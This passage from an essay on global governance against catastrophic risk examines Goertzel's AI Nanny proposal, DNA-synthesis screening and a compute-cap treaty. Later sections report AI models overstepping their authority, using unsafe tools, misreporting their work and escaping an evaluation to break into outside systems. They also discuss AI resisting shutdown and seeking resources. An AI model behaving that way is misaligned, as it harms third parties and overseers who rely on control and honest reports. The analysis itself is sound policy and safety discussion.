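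This last claim is too simple. Weapons can cause fear as well as express it, as they do in the "safe first strike" scenario. Institutions can also create a community. France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1952, only seven years after the war, and have since become close partners. But they did so under American protection and with a common fear of the Soviet Union, whereas a world authority could have no outside protector or enemy.

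Clark's claim that there can be no peace without law is plausible, but law doesn't guarantee peace, even among people who share a government and a language. The United States had both in 1861, along with courts, elections and a constitution that most of its citizens admired, yet its civil war killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

Niebuhr eventually moved part of the way towards his opponents. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) recounts that around 1960 he and Hans Morgenthau, another leading sceptic about world government, concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary. But neither could explain how to create one when the United States and the Soviet Union would never agree to it.

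### What the inspectors could search

Clark and Sohn gave their inspectors wide powers over anything a state might use to prepare for war. Under the 1960 edition, inspectors would regularly visit arms factories, military bases, plants that could be converted to make weapons, and the mines, reactors and laboratories that handled nuclear materials. To search other places, such as a private house, they would need permission from a United Nations court, which would require reasonable grounds for suspicion.

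Those powers suit the problem of rearmament. An army needs thousands of people, large factories and a lot of money, so a country that tried to rebuild one would leave evidence in many places, and any worker could report it.

A private attacker would leave much less evidence. The disarmament law would bind individuals as well as states, so somebody who built a nuclear bomb in a garage would be committing a crime under world law. But regular inspections would not cover the garage, and no court would authorize a search without prior suspicion, so in the "easy nukes" scenario the police would usually not learn about the bomb until it exploded.

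More inspectors would not solve this. If the service had 20,000 inspectors and each made 250 visits a year, they would make 5 million visits annually. They could inspect a million factories and laboratories five times a year, but visiting each of the world's about two billion homes once would take them 400 years.

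## The AI Nanny: giving the watch to a machine

A machine connected to enough cameras might be able to watch two billion homes, which human inspectors can't do. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building such a machine and sketched its design in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, a 2011 essay for *H+ Magazine*. He returned to the idea in a 2012 academic paper, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*. His "AI Nanny" would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and reason about as many kinds of problem as a person can. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people. It would monitor the whole world, stop anyone from developing technologies that humanity can't yet handle, and give up power after a set period.

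The nanny could stop individuals and overrule governments, the two powers that Bostrom thinks a general defence requires. Bostrom gives no overall verdict on those powers, but Goertzel concludes that trying to build a nanny is "probably a good idea". He admits that the prospect irritates him and invites readers to find something better.

### Buying time before the singularity

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) describes an explosion of intelligence in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. Goertzel uses the word "singularity" in much the same way. He thinks the singularity is probably near and that nobody can predict whether it will be wonderful or ruinous. Under the AI Nanny, technology would keep improving, but no machine could set off the explosion until people understood how to make it go well.

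Chalmers had suggested that if no singularity occurs in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people, or machines about as intelligent as people, will have given up trying to create one. The 2012 paper describes one way this could happen. It allows for a nanny that either prevents the singularity permanently or delays it. The essay defends only the temporary version.

Goertzel's argument has five premises:

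- Nobody can realistically halt the advance of technology.
- As it advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
- People will become less and less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters themselves.
- A nanny is much easier to build than a machine that would very probably bring about a good singularity.
- A permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable.

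Goertzel considers the factual premises likely but not certain, and the last premise is a value judgment. To illustrate the danger, he imagines a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining terrorists who want to bring down civilization. Bostrom would call this a Type-1 vulnerability. Robin Hanson could find no data series for the claim that destruction keeps getting easier, so Goertzel is too confident in calling it a clear trend. His argument could still hold without a trend if a single future invention made mass killing easy. But it would fail if a nanny turned out to be as hard to build as the friendlier and more powerful machine, because people would then have little reason to settle for the nanny.

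Goertzel reached the idea by rejecting other futurists' proposals. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted people to give up only the most dangerous lines of research. Goertzel thinks government regulators are too slow to enforce this, so something like a nanny would have to do it for them. Bill Joy and Bill McKibben wanted to give up much more, but Goertzel expects that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see an opportunity. Hugo de Garis expected machines to make humanity obsolete and encouraged people to see this as desirable, which doesn't help people who want humanity to survive.

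Goertzel was most attracted to Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of "Friendly AI", a vastly superhuman machine whose goals would stay good for people no matter how much it rewrote itself. He thought it would be the ideal solution, but in his view nobody had any idea how to build it.

### What the machine would be able to do

The nanny has to recognize dangerous research even when clever people disguise it, so it must be more intelligent than they are. Goertzel limits its intelligence because he thinks creating something massively more intelligent than oneself involves huge and probably irreducible uncertainty. But the limit is fairly loose. He suggests a machine as far above humans as humans are above apes, and compares its work to that of a friendly person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. Humans decide where apes may live and whether their species survive. A gap of that size might make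 the nanny easier to understand than a superintelligence, but people would not be able to overrule it.

The machine would have access to online and physical surveillance systems everywhere. It would also control a huge number of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in homes and other buildings. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon leaves the response to human officers, whereas the nanny could detect someone assembling a bomb and lock the door or send the nearest robot within seconds. Replacing the officers would prevent corrupt ones from protecting accomplices, but it would also remove the possibility of an honest officer refusing an order.

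Goertzel wants the machine to have explicit goals and to choose whatever actions it calculates will best achieve them. The table lists each goal and its apparent purpose.

| Goal | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| A strong inhibition against changing its own goals | A guardian that comes to serve itself |
| A strong inhibition against changing its intelligence quickly | A singularity that starts inside the guardian |
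| A duty to hand the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Permanent rule |
| A duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity | Suffering while people wait |
| A duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals | New weapons and rival machines |
| A strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority would oppose if they knew of them beforehand | Tyranny |
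| A duty to consider suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misread its goals | Lasting harm from a programming mistake |

The protection against tyranny has a large gap because it depends on a strong majority of all humanity objecting. A country of 10 million has about 0.1% of the world's people, so everyone in it could object to what the nanny was doing there and still fall far short of that majority. Persecuted minorities would have the same problem.

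It is also unclear what people would have to know. Suppose the nanny wants to close a medical laboratory whose research would reveal an easy way to start a pandemic. Most people might object if they knew only that the laboratory was closing, and agree if they knew why. But explaining the reason could spread the method, so the nanny would have to decide in secret, judging for itself whether the public would approve.

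### More than a security guard

Goertzel's nanny would have a duty to end disease, unwanted death, and shortages of food, water, housing and computers, whereas a guardian that only prevented catastrophes would leave medicine and economic policy to people. Ending a housing shortage, for example, requires deciding where to build and who gets the land. A machine with this duty and many construction robots would make such decisions all over the world, or press governments to make them. It would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, with much wider responsibilities than Clark and Sohn gave their world authority.

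Removing these welfare goals would make the nanny more minimal, but some of its protection depends on them. As Goertzel words it, the duty concerning dangerous technology covers only its development. It doesn't cover a bomber in the "easy nukes" scenario who uses an existing discovery, or a government that launches missiles it has owned for decades. The goal about involuntary death most clearly requires the nanny to stop these attacks. Goertzel offers his list as a rough sketch, so it would be unfair to read the wording too strictly, and a designer could replace the welfare goals with a direct ban on mass killing.

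The other reason for the welfare goals is harder to remove. About 60 million people die every year, or 12 billion over 200 years, which is ten times the death toll that Bostrom counts as devastation. Ordinary medicine would prevent some of those deaths, and a singularity might not have prevented the rest. But if a good singularity could end disease and ageing, an enormous number of people would die because of the delay unless the nanny prevented many of those deaths itself.

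Goertzel relies on this when he considers the possibility that somebody works out how to build a Friendly AI after only 20 years. People would have to wait another 180 years, but he replies that they wouldn't die in the meantime and would be having "a pretty good time". A nanny limited to security could not promise that. The choice is therefore between a narrow nanny whose delay might do great harm and a generous one that governs almost everything.

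### After 200 years

The handover is supposed to make the arrangement tolerable. A nanny leaves once the children grow up, and Goertzel wants humanity to use the time before the handover to learn what kind of singularity it wants. He admits that 200 years is arbitrary. LessWrong's encyclopedia-style entry *Nanny AI* describes other versions in which the delay ends when certain conditions are met or never ends.

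The handover goal also shows how easily a short instruction can go wrong. Goertzel writes that the nanny must give up control within 200 years, which would allow it to do so after 20, yet his reply about the other 180 years assumes that it has to wait for the full term. The instruction requires the new ruler to be more intelligent but doesn't require it to be friendly, or specify what the nanny should do if no suitable successor exists. Goertzel suggests that people might launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for ending its rule, but they could only ask it to accept this because it would already control the robots.

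Somebody would also have to build the successor while the nanny was suppressing rival machines. The successor must be able to take over from the nanny, and that same ability makes an unauthorized machine dangerous. The nanny would have to tell the two apart, perhaps by letting approved researchers work under supervision. It would then control the research that determines its replacement.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also recommends time limits for new global governance arrangements, so that civilization keeps its options open. When a treaty expires, its members still have their own governments and armies and can stop obeying the institution it created. They could not stop obeying the nanny, so the nanny would have to enforce its own time limit.

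If an AI Nanny refused to give up power, people could not wait for it to die. Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes tend to soften when new leaders are less committed than the old ones, but a machine that keeps the same goals for centuries has no new leaders. This is an advantage if its goals are good, but if they are not, it removes one of the main ways tyrannies have ended.

### Is a safe nanny easier to build?

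According to the LessWrong entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon have argued that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems that stand in the way of Friendly AI. When someone told Goertzel that a nanny would be even harder to build, he replied that, as a scientist and engineer, he found this "wholly implausible".

Separating two tasks resolves part of the disagreement. The builders of a Friendly AI have to give it good goals and make sure that it keeps them while it redesigns itself into something far more intelligent. The nanny's builders can mostly avoid the second task, because the nanny is not allowed to change itself quickly. Goertzel is right to insist that this makes their job easier.

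The nanny's builders still have to give it good goals. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making AGI safe, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) write that these goals would have to be precise enough for the nanny to stop other AGIs from taking control without itself harming human interests. They are unsure how much easier such goals would be to define than those of a less restricted machine. A narrow guardian might need simpler goals, but Goertzel's nanny has to understand what counts as a disease, a scarcity, a voluntary death and a strong majority. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that the proposal is promising but that it is unclear whether it is feasible.

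They also doubt that programmed restrictions would hold. A machine might treat a restriction that blocks its other goals as a problem to solve. If it is forbidden to improve its own intelligence quickly, it could build a copy without that restriction. Goertzel's nanny would have a goal that counts against building such a copy, since the copy might threaten its other goals. But it would also have robot factories and a duty to cure every disease, and a more intelligent helper might cure them sooner. Whether it built one would depend on how its designers had weighted its goals.

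Goertzel doesn't think power itself would corrupt the machine. He argues that the saying "absolute power corrupts absolutely" describes human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to become greedy. This seems right, but Steve Omohundro raised a different worry, that AI systems would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Goertzel replies that Omohundro's reasoning is mainly evolutionary and applies to machines that compete with others of roughly equal strength, whereas the nanny would have no such rivals.

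Sotala and Yampolskiy say the argument rests instead on standard microeconomic theory, which holds that extra resources and continued existence help an agent achieve almost any goal. If so, the nanny could seek resources and resist being switched off even without rivals or a selfish motive. A machine whose goal is to end disease can do more with ten million robots than with one million, and it can do nothing after somebody switches it off. Goertzel's answer addresses competition but not this version of the problem.

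He takes the danger of misread goals more seriously, and calls it a tough problem without a perfect solution. The nanny would be instructed to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its other instructions, but he concedes that it could misunderstand this one too. Making the nanny easier to correct would also make it easier to manipulate, because a persuasive person with bad intentions could talk it into a harmful interpretation.

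AI developers frequently revise the instructions they give their systems. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a recent revision discusses at length how to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and organizes the document around five values that frequently conflict. The revision also moved the rule about controlling side effects to a level where users can override it. Goertzel's nanny would have a strong inhibition against changing its goals, so its designers would have to settle such questions before switching it on.

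When asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after launch, Goertzel answers, "Oops." Elsewhere he says that people should get some sense of how such a machine behaves before they give it too much power, and that it only has to be better than the alternatives. In Bostrom's classification, a nanny with a hidden flaw would be a Type-0 vulnerability.

Some invented numbers show when the gamble would be worth taking. Suppose that civilization faces a 0.1% risk of devastation each year without a nanny, or about 18% over 200 years. Suppose also that a nanny has a 10% chance of failing just as disastrously, and otherwise removes the risk. Launching it would be better than never doing so. But waiting ten years for more research would add a risk of only about 1%, so waiting would be better still if the research cut the chance of failure to below about 9%. If the yearly risk without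 the nanny were 0.01%, the total over 200 years would be about 2%, and the 10% gamble would be a serious mistake.

### Who switches it on?

Goertzel accepts that installing a nanny would "sort of" require a world government. The most powerful governments could cooperate to build it, or one group could build it and turn it on without asking anyone else. He finds both routes conceivable and expects cooperation to become easier once leaders understand the dangers.

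The unilateral route creates a danger before the machine works. Whoever controls the nanny would control the world, so rival governments would have reason to attack early, as they would if a superpower were about to become unbeatable. They would also have reason to rush their own projects and skip tests. In a 2012 paper with Joel Pitt, Goertzel acknowledged that the nanny would have to come to power ethically, and that a machine that rapidly improves itself might be easier to build than a nanny with restrictions. His earlier claim that a self-improving machine would be harder to build was about a safe one, and the easier one might be unsafe. A careful nanny project could therefore lose the race to a less careful competitor.

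The builders might also install a secret command that made the nanny obey only them. Goertzel argues that they would have good reason not to, because others who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. This is a weak safeguard, since builders who had a password could order the nanny to protect them, while honest builders would still be in danger because outsiders couldn't easily tell whether one existed. His other proposal, open development through an international and democratic process, is much better because many independent experts could examine the design before anyone switched it on. But openness would also help competitors who wanted to build an unrestricted version.

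Goertzel later founded SingularityNET, a project that uses blockchains to distribute AI across a network. This approach differs greatly from a single global guardian, but it isn't a retraction of the AI Nanny proposal. People drawn to decentralization could also imagine several AI guardians that monitor one another. This would protect against a fault in one machine, but less well against a mistake they all shared because their designers used the same methods.

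Another objection is that nobody asked to live under a nanny. Goertzel agrees that the idea is odious but says that government is odious too, and necessary because people without one would live under armed gangs. The comparison is only partly fair, because citizens of a democracy can vote a government out, and people under a bad government can sometimes overthrow it or move abroad. Even if most people alive at the launch voted for the nanny, about seven generations would be born under it without a say. Defenders can reply that nobody consents to the government they are born under, or to the risk of dying in a nuclear war. That is true, but the lack of consent gives the builders a reason to let later generations end the arrangement, and Goertzel's design doesn't let them.

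### A superintelligent ruler instead

Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, shares the worry about small groups with powerful technology but argues for a much more powerful machine. Some scholars have suggested that states become slightly less liberal and carry out mass surveillance of their citizens. Torres argues that this would fail because the technologies that make citizens dangerous also weaken the state's ability to enforce its laws. The only plausible escape Torres sees at present is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence under a new social contract.

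The claim that states are weakening is questionable, since AI has also made surveillance far cheaper. Whether states or small groups gain more from new technology probably depends on the technology. For example, states might become very good at finding people who buy suspicious materials but remain helpless against a weapon made from household goods.

Torres and Goertzel also disagree about the order of events. Goertzel wants a guardian that gives people time to learn how to build a friendly superintelligence, whereas Torres wants the superintelligence to be the guardian. Torres's plan avoids building two unprecedented machines and transferring control of the world from one to the other. But it offers no protection until researchers have solved the "control problem" of how to make sure that a machine more intelligent than people benefits them. Torres treats this as a new reason to prioritize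 that problem. The plan comes too late if dangerous weapons are likely to arrive first, which is the situation Goertzel designed the nanny for.

### Whether AI systems keep to a mandate

Goertzel expected engineers to write the first advanced AGI's goals explicitly, as in his own OpenCog project. He conceded that a nanny might be much harder to make if its designers only weakly understood how it represented the world. He was thinking of machines that copy the human brain, but the description fits today's large language models fairly well, since they learn most of their behaviour from data and training. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that a system rewarded for behaving well can pass its tests and then act very differently in an unfamiliar situation.

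In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had fallen short of a much simpler mandate. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, or tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, at times failing to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work, as quoted in Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

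Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and worse at staying within limits. That combination matters more for Goertzel's proposal than any single failure. The article also cites Jain, who told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to balance respect for limits against persistence when something gets in the way. A nanny would need extreme persistence and extreme respect for limits. It would have to pursue plotters who were trying hard to stop it, yet give up at once when a human had a legitimate objection.

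More serious incidents had occurred outside the company's own test systems. During the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that this was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The alleged incidents may vary greatly in seriousness.

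These cases are good evidence that a leading developer could not reliably make its most capable models respect limits, even with strong commercial and legal reasons to do so. They are much weaker evidence that a nanny is impossible. It is unclear from the press accounts how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped, and testers look for situations in which a model will fail. Engineers may also find better methods. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The release suggests the company thought it had dealt with the problem, but doesn't prove that it had.

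OpenAI's staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra and held the model back. The company also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, Bloomberg reports. It has agreed to give four outside organizations access to its models, and one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether the models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. All these measures depend on people being able to stop the system or disconnect it. An AI Nanny would need connections to almost everything to do its job, and Goertzel's design would leave nobody able to withdraw it.

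Testing before the launch could provide only limited reassurance. If a nanny made 10,000 test decisions without a serious mistake, we could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 0.03%. If it then made a million decisions a day, up to 300 of them could still be serious mistakes. The engineers could run many more tests, or follow Goertzel's advice and give the machine power gradually, perhaps starting with a single city. Such a trial would reveal ordinary errors, but people could still take the power back while it ran, so the nanny's behaviour would be only indirect evidence of what it would do once they couldn't.

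## Monitoring materials and machines instead of people

The High-tech Panopticon and the AI Nanny watch everyone because they must stop weapons that nobody has thought of yet. If people already know that a weapon needs something scarce, governments can watch that instead, as the 1946 plan proposed for uranium. Christiano defended this approach in *Surveil things, not people*. He would separate "light" technology, which an individual or small group can easily get, from "heavy" technology, which they can't. People could use light technology freely, while inspectors made sure nobody used the heavy kind for mass destruction or to undermine the inspections. The scheme fails if light technology is enough to cause a catastrophe, so he allows exceptions, such as certain biological materials.

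In biology, Bostrom suggests licensing amateur experimenters and limiting access to the most advanced instruments and information, in addition to vetting laboratory staff. People are now trying to control inputs such as synthetic DNA and AI chips in this way.

### How a company screens a DNA order

Biologists often order DNA online from companies that build it to a given sequence. Laboratories can join the pieces into genes or even whole viral genomes. Someone who designs a dangerous virus on a computer still has to make it, so it makes sense to check DNA orders.

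Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a DNA supplier first checks an order for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other biological risks. If it finds one, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. The second step is necessary because vaccine researchers also need genes from dangerous viruses. Inspectors of nuclear reactors have the same difficulty, because reactors have both civilian and military uses.

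Gammack's company sells synthetic DNA and belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. He calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win customers.

He also worries about the screening software. Most systems compare an order with a database of known threats, but AI can help design sequences that work like a known toxin without closely resembling it. Better software may catch many of these by predicting what a sequence does. But somebody has to decide which functions are dangerous, so screening offers little protection against a kind of threat nobody has imagined.

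### Which rules are binding

The American government first issued guidance on screening in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 a federal framework made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. A new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework in May 2025, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after its deadline.

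NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Laboratories that receive federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which will test both the software and the suppliers by trying to get past them. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

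The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. A new machine may run only jobs that verified software has authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

None of this binds privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also withdraw the policy, as the current one withdrew the 2024 framework.

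A law would be harder to undo. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Department of Commerce to make suppliers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. That June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in an open letter asking Congress to require screening. They argued that AI may erode the lack of knowledge that has kept biological weapons away from people who want them, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports. (The Hong trial found no such effect in novices with mid-2025 models, but screening would be useful even if AI added nothing.)

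Britain still relies on guidance it published in 2024. Ministers are considering a law that would make suppliers check their customers and report suspicious requests, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The European Commission included screening duties in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025, but the act won't be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

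### How much screening covers

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many suppliers screen properly. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose targets for 2030, with more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screening both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers recognizing dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want policies to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious customer can't easily tell which suppliers are lax. That uncertainty is sensible, but it makes it harder for the public to know how well the system works.

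Suppose 80% of suppliers screen their orders, 90% of those recognize a dangerous order, and an attacker chooses a supplier at random. The order then has a 72% chance of being refused. If the attacker tries three suppliers and nobody connects the refusals, the chance that at least one accepts is about 63%. If the first refusal leads to an arrest, the attacker succeeds only 28% of the time. Reporting flagged orders could therefore add a lot of protection, even if no more companies screen.

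Rules in one country also leave suppliers elsewhere free to sell. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. The article proposes adding screening to American-Chinese talks on AI, and considers it promising because the checks are narrow and fairly easy to verify, and neither country has a strong reason to oppose them.

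The United States might also spread the rules through trade. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that if foreign suppliers must screen to sell to American customers, many may adopt screening without a treaty. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions put similar pressure on countries outside it. But a supplier that doesn't need American customers could ignore the requirement, and a malicious buyer would look for such a supplier.

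Other gaps would remain even if every company screened. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the new policy, quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, who points out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use and that a dangerous pathogen doesn't have to begin with synthetic DNA. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or replace old machines, but they don't have to. Gronvall supports screening but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural epidemics too. Two other scientists quoted in the account, Drew Endy and Kevin Esvelt, welcome the policy as real progress, though Endy doubts that NIST will have the money to do everything it now has to do.

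### Selling synthesis as a service

Bostrom's idea of leaving all DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies goes further than any of these rules, because everyone else would have to order DNA from them.

A small number of suppliers is easier to supervise. If each company has a 2% chance of a serious lapse in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one lapse is about 87% with 100 companies and 10% with five. Five companies could also compare orders more easily than 100. But each lapse would affect more orders, and customers might pay more, wait longer and lose trade secrets to a supplier that also worked for their competitors.

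Under the American rule for benchtop machines, the laboratory keeps the machine, but approved software has to authorize each job. Bostrom's plan would instead have suppliers keep the machines on their own premises. The American compromise preserves much of the convenience that his plan would give up, but it depends on people not tampering with machines they physically control.

Either approach could block one route to "moderately easy bio-doom", but neither helps if a team can make the pathogen without ordering anything unusual.

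### A draft agreement on superintelligence

Advanced AI depends on a different scarce input, specialized chips. Developers train the largest models on thousands of these chips, and few companies can make them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed using this dependence to enforce a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

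A more detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They think such an AI could cause human extinction and that nobody knows how to make it safe. The halt might last decades and would end once certain conditions were met, such as researchers having a record of several years of solving problems of controlling AI.

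The main limit applies to training, the process that gives a model its abilities. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement would exempt safe, specialized uses of AI such as self-driving cars.

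To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. It would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through company records, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new chips, which would be easier, because the danger depends on how many chips are outside the system, even if they are a small share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary registration would work, since each superpower would assume that the other was hiding chips.

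Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is Nvidia's AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at half capacity, 16 of them take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴. A private group could therefore do small projects, but a forbidden one would take years.

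Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need continuing physical access, but Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace many of the visits.

A state that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If it worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. As drafted, those means could include force, which would be extremely dangerous against a nuclear-armed country.

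The coalition might also have little time to respond. A facility with 100,000 H100s working at half capacity could perform 10²⁴ operations in under six hours and 10²⁶ in about 23 days. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, but a country that expelled the inspectors could start at once. By contrast, the American consultants of 1946 expected a year's warning if a state seized an atomic plant. Scher and colleagues admit that destroying the chips and closing the factories might lengthen the warning to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could still benefit from existing AI, and they rely on strong verification and a willingness to act quickly.

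### How quickly the threshold slips

The 10²⁴ FLOP limit stays the same while programmers learn to do more with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold every year. If that continued for five years, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 243 times less, or about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, below even the level at which monitoring starts. The 16 unregistered H100s that would need four years for the training today could then do it in six days.

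In five years, a permitted training run just below 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is 60 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

The rate is uncertain. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in his 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the rate was about fourfold a year. The table shows what these rates would mean if they continued.

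| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Fall after five years | Time until a 10²⁴ ability needs only 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | about 20 times | 7.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 times | about 180 times | 4.4 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 243 times | 4.2 years |
| Amodei | 4 times | 1,024 times | 3.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | about 4,100 times | 2.8 years |

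The fast end gives a fall about 200 times larger than the slow end, but even the slow end would make a fixed threshold ineffective within the decades the halt might last. Cheaper chips would make the problem worse. If a dollar also bought 30% more computing every year, the cost of the same training would fall by a factor of about 900 in five years at the threefold rate.

Governments could respond by lowering the limits each year. To keep pace with a threefold annual trend, they would have to cut the allowance from 16 chips to about a fifteenth of one H100 within five years. Many gaming computers exceed that limit, so inspectors would have to monitor homes, which would remove the main advantage of watching machines instead of people. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

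Sudden advances are harder to handle than a steady trend. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design used in today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold rate. Another such invention might come with little warning.

### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. The agreement would forbid work that makes general AI more capable or violations harder to detect. If this slowed the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to 1.2-fold, the compute needed for a given ability would take about 25 years to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, instead of four. A long halt needs the research limits because chip controls alone would mostly delay more capable AI.

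Restrictions on AI research are also much harder to enforce without intruding on people. A large group of chips uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues expect only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the necessary skills. Governments would rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers, and would check that the permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

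Monitoring even 50,000 researchers would cover only about one person in 160,000, which is far less surveillance than the Panopticon. It could still be quite intrusive for those researchers, because an official who wants to know whether someone is working on a forbidden idea has to ask about their notes, conversations and spare time. The number of people monitored might also grow, since work that requires an expert today may later become an exercise for students, and AI systems can increasingly help with the research.

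Supporters of restricting AI research can point to existing limits on nuclear research, which most people accept. But a nuclear bomb also needs uranium or plutonium. If better algorithms eventually made ordinary computers sufficient for dangerous AI, governments would have no comparable material to control and would have to restrict knowledge itself. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and defend the ones on AI only because they see no other way to prevent superintelligence.

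### Who would control the chips

The agreement would also give a lot of power to a few governments. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could add other states. Scher and colleagues want to limit how many parties must consent to changes, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Most countries would then live under rules they had little power to change. Neither member of a two-member council can be outvoted, so the council could discipline a small country much more easily than it could discipline China or the United States. The Soviet veto that Gromyko insisted on in 1946 would have had the same effect.

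Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralized computing, monitored training and lists of researchers. But they argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. They suggest limiting the authority's remit, sharing control among states and making its work transparent.

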